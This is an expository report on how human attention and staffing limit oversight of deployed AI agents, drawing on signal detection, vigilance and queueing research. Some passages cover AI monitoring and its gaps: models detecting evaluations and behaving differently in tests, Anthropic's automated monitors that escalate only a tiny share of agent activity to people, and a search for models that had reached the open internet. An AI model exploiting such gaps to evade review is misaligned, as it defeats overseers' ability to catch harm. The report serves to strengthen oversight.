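# How far human attention and risk perception limit oversight of widely deployed AI systems

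## What overseeing a deployed AI system asks of people

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does, with the ability and authority to correct or stop it. Monitoring is the part of oversight that involves gathering and examining information about the system after its release. Someone who reads every log but cannot correct or stop the system is only monitoring it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a briefing from the EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS), describes how the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

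Reviewers are the people who examine an AI system's output. Some are paid to do this, but many are users checking the output before they rely on it. When the system is an agent, meaning it uses tools to take actions such as running code or sending messages, reviewers must also judge what it is doing or has already done.

At a hypothetical company, AI agents perform 1,000,000 actions a day. One in 10,000 is harmful, such as a refund paid twice or a customer's address sent to a stranger, so there are 100 harmful actions a day. The company's 20 reviewers can attend to only a small part of the activity, and nearly all of what they see is fine. Like anyone else, they may also worry about some failures more than their frequency or harm warrants.

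### Why testing before release is not enough

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published as NIST AI 800-4 by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, the US standards institute, explains why a company cannot find every problem before launch. Developers mostly test in controlled environments, while real users bring requests and circumstances that the tests did not cover. The same model can behave differently when given the same input twice. A released system also includes tools, servers and filters around the model, each of which can go wrong. Some models have also detected that they were being evaluated, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

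Tests before launch can also miss harmful actions simply because such actions are rare. Suppose the company had tested 1,000 actions that perfectly resembled real ones. If 1 in 10,000 actions was harmful, the chance of seeing no harmful action would have been about 90%. Even with 10,000 test actions, the chance would have been about 37%.

Operating conditions also differ from what designers expected. EDPS cites the fatal 2016 crash in which a Tesla on autopilot failed to detect a white truck crossing a highway against a bright sky. The briefing warns that a system in unfamiliar conditions may register high uncertainty and still carry on without handing over to a person, unless its designers built in a mechanism for stopping or escalating.

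### Before, during and after the action

People can step in at three points. They can approve an action before it happens, as when a coding assistant asks the user for permission to delete a folder. They can watch while it happens, as when a supervisor follows a chatbot's live conversations with customers and takes over one that is going badly. Or they can audit afterwards, as when an accounts clerk checks last week's automated refunds for any that the company should not have paid.

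Practitioners use shorthand for much the same division. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a human as "in the loop" when they approve each decision, "on the loop" when they monitor the system and intervene on exceptions, and "over the loop" when they set objectives and review aggregate performance.

EDPS regards oversight during live operation as the most consequential, because the operator can still intervene before an output takes effect. That seems right, but the advantage depends on the operator having time to intervene. Requiring approval guarantees that time, but a person must then decide on every action while the agent waits. Monitoring lets the system run at its own speed, so the person has to notice a problem and react before the damage is done.

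Auditors arrive too late to prevent the harm they are examining, but they can see patterns that no single action reveals. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the contrast with hospital examples. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report for one patient is overseeing in real time. A system designer who follows the same kind of tool across many cases may find that its performance has drifted and retrain it, while a compliance officer may use patients' reports to insist on retraining. Detecting unequal treatment of different patient groups also requires looking across many decisions. The three points are therefore better treated as complements than as rivals, although the same limited supply of people has to staff all of them.

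### What practitioners say about the work

There is little documentation of how organisations cope with this in practice, and NIST AI 800-4 is useful mainly because it draws on what people said when asked. The centre held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one for federal staff (33 attendees), one for outside experts (26) and a larger one for members of NIST's AI consortium (157). These figures add up to 216, but the publication reports over 250 participants. Rao and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme.

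They arrived at six categories of monitoring, each with its own question:

| Category | What the monitoring is meant to establish |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system continues to work as intended |
| Operational | Whether service stays consistent across the infrastructure |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent to people and its outputs are of high quality |
| Security | Whether the system is secure against attack and misuse |
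| Compliance | Whether the system adheres to laws, rules and directives |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing |

The breadth of the list matters for staffing. At the invented company, a reviewer checking refunds covers part of the functionality row and perhaps some compliance, and someone else has to cover the rest. Human factors took up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while the reverse was true of security. Rao and colleagues suggest that the human side may be relatively underexplored.

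One listed barrier to scaling is the need to expand human monitoring as fast as organisations roll systems out to new users and sites. Attendees asked how to combine human checking with the use of one language model to judge another's output, but nobody had a settled answer. According to one of the reviewed papers, people may be unable to keep up with the speed and complexity of live monitoring.

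Attendees repeatedly raised cost as a concern. They cited the "significant costs of comprehensive monitoring", the extra expense wherever a human has to be in the loop, and the strain that long agent tasks put on resources. They said some organisations may avoid monitoring because of the cost. Money alone would not solve the problem, because attendees also had trouble hiring qualified experts and training existing staff. One attendee warned that an organisation short of AI expertise could end up with "blind spots and overconfidence". The overconfidence is probably worse, since an organisation that knows its blind spots can at least look for help.

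These remarks come from near-verbatim, anonymous notes, and the speakers were people NIST convened because they work on the subject. The remarks show which difficulties practitioners meet, but not how common each one is. They date from spring 2025, and the literature review stopped that June.

### Two older accounts of the problem

People complained that they could not keep up with information long before AI agents existed. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon gave this complaint its best-known form in *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), in a passage reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015). He reasoned that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Organisations therefore have to allocate attention.

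Simon argued that most of the burden of information falls on the recipient, who may spend hours reading a newspaper, for example. Similarly, an AI agent's log is easy to produce but takes a reviewer minutes to read. Simon also argued that a new information system reduces the demand on an organisation's attention only if it absorbs more information than it produces. A monitoring dashboard fails this test if it adds a screen without reducing the amount anyone has to read.

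Simon explains why attention runs short. *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, explains why the task left to people is so hard. Bainbridge was writing about process plants and aircraft flight decks.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of those they don't. In a highly automated plant, the operator's remaining tasks are to monitor the machine and, when it fails, to take over or call someone who can.

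Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process smoothly to a new level in a few moves, but after long enough spent only watching, they make it swing back and forth around the target, as an inexperienced operator would. They also lose knowledge and the feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get that feel. Yet people take over when something is wrong, and the job then calls for more skill than usual.

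A person monitoring a source on which almost nothing happens cannot maintain effective attention for more than about half an hour, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms. Somebody then has to notice when the alarms stop working, but an operator who has seen the equipment run acceptably for a long time will not be watching it closely.

Bainbridge identified a problem that would remain even if operators never got bored. The company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it works properly. When a computer decides faster, on more dimensions and by more exact criteria than a person can, no person can verify in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If the job was automated because human judgement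 fell short, it is unclear whose decision should prevail when the operator and the computer disagree. Bainbridge concluded that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may require the greatest investment in training operators.

Some parts of Bainbridge's argument carry over better than others. Reviewing refunds doesn't require the manual skill of adjusting a valve, but her point about checking a superior machine applies, if anything, more strongly now. She had in mind decisions that engineers could fully specify, so the person checking at least had a rule to check against. Gaube and colleagues observe that today's systems are probabilistic and opaque, that their effectiveness can change over time, and that agents act on their own across many steps. A reviewer of such a system often has no written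 rule to check its actions against.

### Catches, misses and false alarms

Whether a reviewer copes with this task is something that one can measure, and the measuring starts from a small table. Suppose a reviewer examines 1,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. The prevalence, the share of examined cases that contain a failure, is then 10%, far above the invented company's 1 in 10,000, but it keeps the numbers readable. Each action is either harmful or harmless, and the reviewer either flags it or lets it pass:

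| | Reviewer flags it | Reviewer passes it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful (100) | 84 catches | 16 misses |
| Harmless (900) | 143 false alarms | 757 correct passes |

The catch rate is 84 out of 100, or 84%, so the miss rate is 16%. The false alarm rate is 143 out of 900, about 16%.

Two different things produce these numbers. One is sensitivity, how well the reviewer can tell harmful actions from harmless ones. The other is the threshold, how much evidence the reviewer wants before flagging anything. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that began with problems such as spotting a faint stimulus, separates them, and Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people checking AI outputs. Here is the same batch of actions under different thresholds, and then with a sharper reviewer:

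| | Catches | Misses | False alarms | Correct passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold (flags only on strong evidence) | 69 | 31 | 60 | 840 |
| Middle threshold | 84 | 16 | 143 | 757 |
| Lax threshold (flags on slight suspicion) | 93 | 7 | 278 | 622 |
| Sharper reviewer, middle threshold | 93 | 7 | 60 | 840 |

Moving from the strict to the lax threshold, the reviewer misses 24 fewer harmful actions but raises 218 more false alarms, without becoming any more skilled. The sharper reviewer misses as few harmful actions as the lax one and raises as few false alarms as the strict one, which changing the threshold alone could not achieve.

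In the theory's notation, H is the catch rate, F is the false alarm rate, and Z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean. Sensitivity is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), and the threshold, or criterion, is c = −½[Z(H) + Z(F)]. For the middle row, Z(0.84) is about 1 and Z(0.16) is about −1, so d′ is 2 and c is 0. The strict and lax rows also have a d′ of 2, but c is 0.5 for the strict row and −0.5 for the lax row. The sharper reviewer has a d′ of 3.

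Accuracy alone does not show any of this. The strict reviewer judges 909 of 1,000 actions correctly and the lax reviewer 715, even though the strict reviewer lets through more than four times as much harm. A reviewer who approved every action without reading it would be right about 900.

An interface can change how much evidence people need before they make a judgment, even when their accuracy stays the same. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a given theme was present in a set of 16 words. Some worked alone, some received a recommendation from an AI that was right 70% of the time, and some received tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity (the ability to tell the cases apart) differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence to declare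 a theme present than people who worked alone, with a criterion 0.19 to 0.34 lower, depending on the design. People who knew more about the task told the cases apart better, but their thresholds shifted just as much. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, and the direction of the shift may well differ for reviewers working through a refund queue. Still, a company that tracked only its reviewers' accuracy would miss such a shift.

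A manager can change reviewers' threshold for raising an alarm by instructing them, and the right threshold depends on how harmful a miss is compared with a false alarm. Raising reviewers' sensitivity takes more than instruction. According to Gaube and colleagues, reviewers must have access to the relevant evidence, detect it, and interpret it correctly.

People usually judge the harm from a missed error partly by opinion and partly from records. Their opinion reflects risk perception, which is their judgement of how likely and how serious a harm is, as distinct from its measured frequency and severity. Risk perception determines what people look for, so a reviewer who fears leaks of personal data will open the actions that touch customer records and skip the refunds. Whether the reviewer then notices a leak depends on attention. Forty minutes into a quiet shift, the same reviewer may have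 a leaked address on the screen and miss it.

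## Estimating how much there is to review and how many people it takes

A leaked address has to reach a reviewer's screen before anyone can catch it or miss it. How often that happens depends on how many reviewers there are, and a short calculation gives the number a company would need:

People needed = (actions per day × share sent to people × seconds per review) ÷ productive seconds per reviewer per day

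Productive seconds are the time a reviewer spends on reviews, leaving out breaks, meetings and training. If a review at the invented company takes 30 seconds and a reviewer has six productive hours (21,600 seconds) a day, each reviewer completes 720 reviews a day. The 20 reviewers together cover 14,400 of the 1,000,000 actions, or 1.44%. Covering every action would take about 1,389 people.

If the company picks those 14,400 actions at random, reviewers will see an average of about 1.4 of the day's 100 harmful actions. On almost one day in four, they will see none. Each reviewer would see a harmful action about once every 14 working days.

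The 30-second review time is the least certain of these assumptions. Checking a refund against the order and the customer's earlier messages could easily take two minutes. At that pace, the team would cover 0.36% of actions, and reviewing all of them would take 5,556 people. A company can find its own figure by timing careful reviews of real cases. Dividing the hours its reviewers work by the number of items they review is easier, but the result will be too low if they are already rushing.

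The result is also only the number of reviewers on duty each day. The employer needs more staff than that because AI agents run at weekends too. If each reviewer works five days a week, keeping 1,389 on duty every day requires about 1,944 employees, before allowing for holidays and illness.

No plausible change to the seconds per review or the reviewers' hours brings the total near 20 people. Even at 10 seconds a review, full coverage would take 463 people. The only input the company can cut by a factor of a hundred is the share sent to people. Some software firms have cut that share to zero. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes StrongDM's instruction to its coding agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Individual users also review a smaller share once they come to trust a coding agent. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises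 as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes them stepping in mainly when something seems unusual.

### Why the queue grows before reviewers run out of time

The formula uses averages, but actions that need review arrive in bursts. One reviewer who needs an average of 30 seconds per item can handle 120 items an hour. If items arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the standard queueing formula gives the average wait as the average review time multiplied by u ÷ (1 − u), where u is the fraction of time the reviewer is busy.

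| Reviewer busy | Items arriving per hour | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 | 30 seconds |
| 80% | 96 | 2 minutes |
| 90% | 108 | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 114 | 9.5 minutes |
| 99% | about 119 | about 50 minutes |

Going from 90% to 99% busy adds only 11 items an hour but makes the wait 11 times as long, because a reviewer can clear a backlog only in spare time and can't save spare time from a quiet spell for later. Suppose a burst leaves 12 extra items in the queue. A reviewer who is normally busy half the time can handle 60 extra items an hour and clears them in 12 minutes. A reviewer who is normally 90% busy can handle only 12 extra items an hour, so the same burst takes an hour to clear, and another will probably arrive in the meantime. At 100% busy, the queue has no stable length.

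Sharing one queue among many reviewers shortens waits considerably. With 20 reviewers who are each busy 90% of the time, the average wait is only about 8 seconds, because one of them is usually about to finish. At 99%, it is well over two minutes. Waits still rise as steeply as before, but the rise begins when reviewers are busier.

How much this matters depends on when people step in. Auditors checking yesterday's refunds can be busy all day because the refunds can wait, but delays matter more for approvals and live supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the failure modes of systems in which many agents interact. A company that wants quick answers therefore has to plan for idle time. If its reviewers are busy 80% of the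 time, it needs 1,736 of them instead of 1,389.

### What overload looks like

Suppose the invented company's manager decides that 1.44% is too little and sends 5% of actions, or 50,000 a day, to the same 20 people. If they still spend 30 seconds on each action, they finish 14,400 and the backlog grows by 35,600 a day. If the manager insists that they clear the queue every day, they can spend an average of only 8.6 seconds on each action. That is too little time to compare a refund with an order, so reviewers will approve most of what they see.

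Overload can therefore show up as a growing backlog, less time spent on each item or a rising approval rate. The backlog is the hardest to overlook, while the other two can be mistaken for efficiency. The approval rate is also a poor measure of overload when failures are very rare. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, even perfect reviewers would approve 99.99% of a random sample. Time per item is more useful in that case, provided the company knows how long a careful review takes.

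The best record of these changes in a working organisation comes from software. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to use AI to double the number of pull requests each of them merged.

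They roughly managed it. By the end of the period, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The amount of reading per reviewer grew even more, because the median pull request had grown from 35 changed lines to 61.

At first, a backlog built up. When delays peaked in 2025, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests took about 66 hours or more from first commit to merge. Delays then eased, but mainly because more changes bypassed human review. For pull requests with a comment written by a person, the same threshold rose from about 63 hours before the surge to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026.

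Meanwhile the reviewing itself became thinner:

| Share of pull requests receiving | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their silent approvals roughly doubled, so almost all the extra load was approved without comment. A reviewer who approves silently may still have read every line and found nothing to say, and the data that He and colleagues had did not show how long anyone spent reading. They found that AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than other changes by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. But that time includes any period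 when a change sat waiting, so it is a poor measure of attention.

Although review had become thinner, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but they warn that such measures miss defects, incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company measured success by merged pull requests, which captured the extra output but not the change in who was checking it.

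This was a single company with an unlimited budget for AI tools and an unusually strong push to use them, so others may see smaller increases, but increases are probably common. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* describes review volumes outgrowing capacity across organisations and links the overload to fatigue and to shallow or skipped reviews. By mid-2026, human code review had also become the bottleneck at the AI developer Anthropic, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

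### Working back from the reliability a company wants

So far the share of work sent to people has been whatever the staff could manage. A company can instead decide how reliable the combined work of agents and people must be, and calculate the share from that. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calculates it this way for agents that audit hospital records. One audit question was whether an intensive-care patient had developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan.

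Each of 16 agent systems judged 750 cases and gave a confidence level for each verdict. Chatrath and colleagues tested a policy under which the hospital would accept verdicts above a confidence threshold and send the rest to a clinician. They set each system's threshold using half the cases and tested it on the other half. A system qualified if they could be 95% confident that at least 76% of the final verdicts would be correct.

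Working alone, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 was right 72.5%, so they would tie on an ordinary accuracy ranking. But to qualify, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its correct verdicts from its wrong ones, so a smaller set of doubtful cases contained more of the errors. Across the 16 systems, this ability was almost unrelated to accuracy.

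For Sonnet 5, the policy accepted 70.4% of verdicts without review, and about 84% of those were right. People handled the other 29.6%, and the researchers assumed they succeeded 90% of the time, which gives an overall reliability of 85.6%. This is well above 76%, partly because the researchers built in a safety margin and partly because a system that uses only a few distinct confidence levels allows only a few possible thresholds. Small differences between systems at a single target therefore mean little.

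The main weakness of these results is that they depend on an assumed human success rate of 90%, since no clinician reviewed the cases for this study. GPT-5.4 would stop qualifying if reviewers were right less than 80.5% of the time, while Sonnet 5 would still qualify with reviewers who were right only 67.7% of the time. The assumption also means that no amount of review could have raised the overall success rate above 90%. Once the target reached 85%, every system needed people to review more than 90% of cases.

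At the invented company's scale, reviewing 39.2% of actions would take 544 people and reviewing 29.6% would take 411, so a better-ranked queue would save 133 reviewers. These percentages don't carry over to the company, because the audit agents were wrong in about a quarter of cases and the company's agents do harm in only 1 in 10,000. With harm that rare, a good ranking could leave the company far fewer actions to review, but a poor one could leave nearly all the harm unreviewed.

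### Loads where agents are already numerous

Anthropic's September 2026 post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures for the company's own research and engineering agents and proposes reporting such numbers regularly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and that the company analysed more than 1 billion of their decisions that month. That is over 32 million decisions a day, and reading them all at 30 seconds each would take about 45,000 reviewers.

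Software does nearly all of this work instead. One automated monitor checks every action before the agent takes it, and in August it blocked about 1 decision in 47,000, or nearly 700 a day. Another examines the agents' records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review, of which about 50 go to people. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* gives the flagging rate as one to two transcripts per 1,000, which implies 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. The escalation process therefore sends people roughly one transcript in every one to two million.

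Fifty cases at half an hour each come to 25 hours, less than a week's work for one reviewer. Human time clearly does not limit this last stage, and Anthropic could send reviewers far more cases. The protection depends almost entirely on whether the software picks the right 50. These are the company's own figures, and they leave out whatever the engineers who assign the tasks notice as they supervise the work.

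When the total is large, flagging even a small share can leave people with more than they can review. In a separate search for models that had reached the open internet, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts and flagged 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for closer review, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. At an optimistic 30 seconds per transcript, 20 reviewers would need about 639 working days to read the flagged ones. Anthropic used its own models for much of the search, along with tools for examining what happens inside a model, and still didn't find a January incident until August.

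Driverless taxis offer a different kind of staffing figure, because the car requests help when it needs it. In a February 2026 letter to US Senator Edward Markey, Waymo said it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one person for about every 43 cars. They respond to a car's requests for help with a confusing scene but don't steer it. Cruise, a rival that has since closed its taxi service, said in late 2023 that it had one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars and that its cars were getting help 2–4% of the time. Multiplying these figures implies that each assistant was busy 30–80% of the time, which left some slack for bursts of requests.

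These ratios would mislead a company that used them to staff a review team, because a remote assistant deals only with situations the car has recognised as difficult. A car that misjudges a scene with full confidence sends no request, so it adds nothing to the assistants' workload. The worst agent actions at the invented company may well go unflagged too, since an agent that pays a refund twice presumably doesn't detect a problem.

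### Do control-room limits apply to reviewers?

Process plants have spent decades studying how many alarms one person can handle. The usual benchmarks come from EEMUA 191, a guide from a British-based association of industrial equipment users, and ISA-18.2, an American standard. Both rate an average of about one alarm every ten minutes per operator as very likely to be acceptable. ISA-18.2 sets the most an operator can manage at about two every ten minutes, or 12 an hour, and defines a flood as more than ten in ten minutes.

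The invented company's reviewers get through 120 items an hour, ten times that maximum. That alone doesn't make their job impossible, because responding to an alarm differs from doing a routine review. An alarm is supposed to mean that something needs a response soon. The operator has to find the cause, decide what to do and watch whether it works while running the rest of the plant. A reviewer's item is nearly always harmless and can often wait, and the reviewer doesn't have to run a plant at the same time. For a queue of routine refunds, timing careful reviews therefore gives a better limit than using one set for control-room alarms.

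The benchmark fits much better when an item needs investigation, such as when an automated monitor flags an agent that may be copying customer records and a reviewer must read back through its session and decide whether to stop it. At 6 to 12 such alerts an hour, 20 reviewers with six productive hours each could handle 720 to 1,440 a day, or about 0.07% to 0.14% of the company's actions. They could review all 100 harmful actions if the monitor flags them and false alarms don't exceed the remaining capacity. But the hourly rate is a long-run average, and alerts can arrive much faster. If a faulty update sets off 300 alerts in ten minutes, each reviewer gets 15, which is more than an hour's work even at the faster rate.

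## Why reviewers miss rare failures

Even with a short queue and plenty of time, reviewers miss some of the harmful actions they are shown. Psychologists have traced such misses to three causes: attention fades during a long watch, people search less thoroughly for things they seldom find, and they check a machine less when it is usually right. These often occur together, but supervisors have good reason to tell them apart, because a remedy for one may not address the others. A rest break, for example, can restore attention, but harmful actions will be just as rare afterward.

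### Attention fades during a watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching for blips from German submarines. Although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard, they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, and he published his "clock test" in 1948. Participants spent two hours watching a pointer move round a plain dial, one step a second, and had to respond when they saw it make a double jump, which happened 12 times each half hour. Accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more gradually, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. Across later experiments, the decline was typically complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

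Performance can decline sooner in real jobs than in the laboratory. Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026), in *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, cite a review of military, hospital, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work in which performance deteriorated within 5 to 15 minutes. They also acknowledge that laboratory declines don't always carry over to the workplace and that experienced operators can sometimes compensate.

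Researchers disagree about why this vigilance decrement happens. Some attribute it to overload, because watching is hard work that uses up limited mental resources. Others attribute it to underload, because so little happens that people start responding automatically and their minds wander. A supervisor would lighten the task to address overload, but make it more engaging to address underload.

Neither depleted mental resources nor boredom explains all the evidence. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, point out that depleted resources don't explain why performance falls so quickly or why a brief break restores it. Mackworth found that a telephone call in the middle of the watch could reduce or remove the decline. Boredom doesn't easily explain declines in complex, engaging tasks. Experiments that made the task harder gave conflicting results. Detection declined from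 the first signal when people watched three displays at once, but hardly declined when others watched 6 to 36 sources for several hours, although they missed many signals throughout.

In *The vigilance decrement*, a review of 75 years of vigilance research, Klein and Feltmate (2025) conclude that no single explanation will cover every case. A supervisor therefore can't assume that either busier or less busy reviewers will be more alert.

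Some of the decline may occur because reviewers' threshold for flagging harmful actions becomes stricter late in a shift, even though their ability to detect those actions (their sensitivity) hasn't changed. In a 1977 review, the psychologist John Swets found that thresholds consistently became stricter with time, and that this often accounted for the whole decline. Where sensitivity did fall, it fell by about 20%. One explanation for the stricter thresholds is that people begin a watch expecting more signals than there are, then gradually report fewer as they learn the true rate.

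By 1995 the evidence seemed to point instead to a loss of sensitivity. Judi See and colleagues pooled 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity declined in the great majority. But in 2016 David Thomson and colleagues argued that much of this decline could be an artefact of how sensitivity is calculated. Suppose a reviewer raises no false alarms early or late in a shift, while the catch rate falls from 84% to 69%. A stricter threshold should reduce false alarms as well as catches, but false alarms can't fall below zero. Calculated sensitivity therefore falls even if only the threshold has changed.

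Thomson and colleagues asked people to pick out the names of four-legged animals from a stream of words. For one group, the stream also included the names of other creatures as lures, which led to enough false alarms to measure. Comparing responses to the animals and the lures showed that people's threshold for responding had become stricter, but they were no worse at telling the two apart.

That experiment didn't settle the matter for every kind of task. In 2021, Jason McCarley and Yusuke Yamani used a method that also estimates how often people fail to respond at all, and found strong evidence of lower sensitivity, a stricter threshold and more lapses. Other researchers then applied the method to a large earlier dataset and found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate think it would be wrong to rule out losses of sensitivity altogether. That seems right,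 but the evidence for lapses and stricter thresholds is more secure.

A supervisor can recognise a vigilance decrement by comparing the same reviewers at different points in a session. If there is one, reviewers catch fewer failures as the time since their last break grows, respond more slowly to those they catch, and recover after an interruption. If false alarms are common enough to measure and also fall, reviewers probably either need more evidence before they flag a failure or sometimes stop looking. Long gaps without any response suggest that they have stopped looking.

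### People search less for what they rarely find

Even a reviewer five minutes into a shift can miss a failure because failures are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) demonstrated this effect in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*. They had people look for a tool among overlapping photographs of other objects, in pictures loosely resembling airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1 picture in 100 did.

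Wolfe and colleagues suggested that people give up sooner when they keep finding nothing. After a run of pictures without the tool they are looking for, they spend less time on each picture and eventually stop before finding a tool that is there. Eye-tracking studies support this. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look directly at fewer objects when targets are rare.

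Later work found that when targets are rare, people change how much evidence they require before reporting one, as well as how long they look. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Most compared targets that appeared 2–5% of the time with targets that appeared about half the time. People's thresholds for reporting a target were stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare, a very large effect. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change.

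The true effect may be smaller, because less precise studies found larger shifts, which can be a sign that small studies with weak results were never published. The researchers also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

The shift was also larger, by nearly one standard deviation, when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Reviewers of AI agents seldom get such prompt feedback, so many laboratory experiments probably exaggerate the effect for them. In some experiments where people sorted items into categories without feedback, rarity had the opposite effect, and they began to count borderline cases as members of the rare category. A reviewer judging whether an agent's messages are rude could likewise become stricter as truly rude messages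 became rarer. Searches for a definite object have not reliably shown this reversal.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, raised a different objection. They suspected that people often noticed the rare target but had already pressed the key for "absent". They ran a similar search with 20 people and gave half of them a key for correcting their previous answer:

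| Pictures containing a target | Missed, no correction possible | Missed, after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When participants could correct their responses, the difference between the three rates was no longer statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that most of the extra misses were hasty key presses rather than failures to see. But with only ten people in each group, they could have overlooked a moderate effect. Hasty key presses are also less likely to explain misses in radiology, because participants took less than three seconds on average to respond, while radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray.

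Experienced radiologists seem to miss a larger share of cancers when cancers are rare. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of an urban hospital over nine months. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers, according to HealthManagement's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. When six radiologists read the same 100 cases in one session, with cancer in half of them, they missed 12%. These figures don't measure the hospital's usual performance, because the researchers chose the cases for the study. Working conditions differed as well as prevalence, since the radiologists knew they were in an experiment only in the second setting.

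However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* describes an experiment in which neither experts nor novices missed more lesions when lesions were rare. This may be because the task was fairly easy, so people made few errors of any kind.

The rarity of each kind of target also matters. In the mobile game Airport Scanner, players inspect luggage for 78 kinds of forbidden item. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, by Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs, analysed millions of these searches. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The stakes are lower in a game than at a security checkpoint, but a laboratory could not easily collect enough searches to study such rare items.

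This is a problem for the invented company, where 1 action in 10,000 is harmful. Any one failure mode, such as sending an address to a stranger, might account for only 1 in 100,000. Showing reviewers more duplicate refunds might keep them alert to duplicate refunds but do little to help them catch leaked addresses.

A supervisor can recognise the effect of rarity by comparing similar failures in queues where failures are common and queues where they are rare. When failures are rare, reviewers catch a smaller share of them, raise fewer false alarms and pass harmless items more quickly. Unlike a vigilance decrement, the effect appears early in the shift, once reviewers have learned the failure rate, and a break doesn't remove it.

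Effort alone probably won't stop reviewers from missing rare failures. Fleck and Mitroff warned their participants against answering "absent" automatically, but those who had no key for correcting their answers still missed 31% of the rarest targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe's group tried, including slowing people down and having them search in pairs. Only one increased detection, and it also increased false alarms.

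### People check a reliable machine less

In the experiments described so far, people searched for targets without help. Someone reviewing an AI agent usually also sees the agent's answer, which can reduce checking in two ways. Reviewers may become complacent and not look for evidence of errors because the system has been working. Those who do look can still show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output despite evidence that it is wrong.

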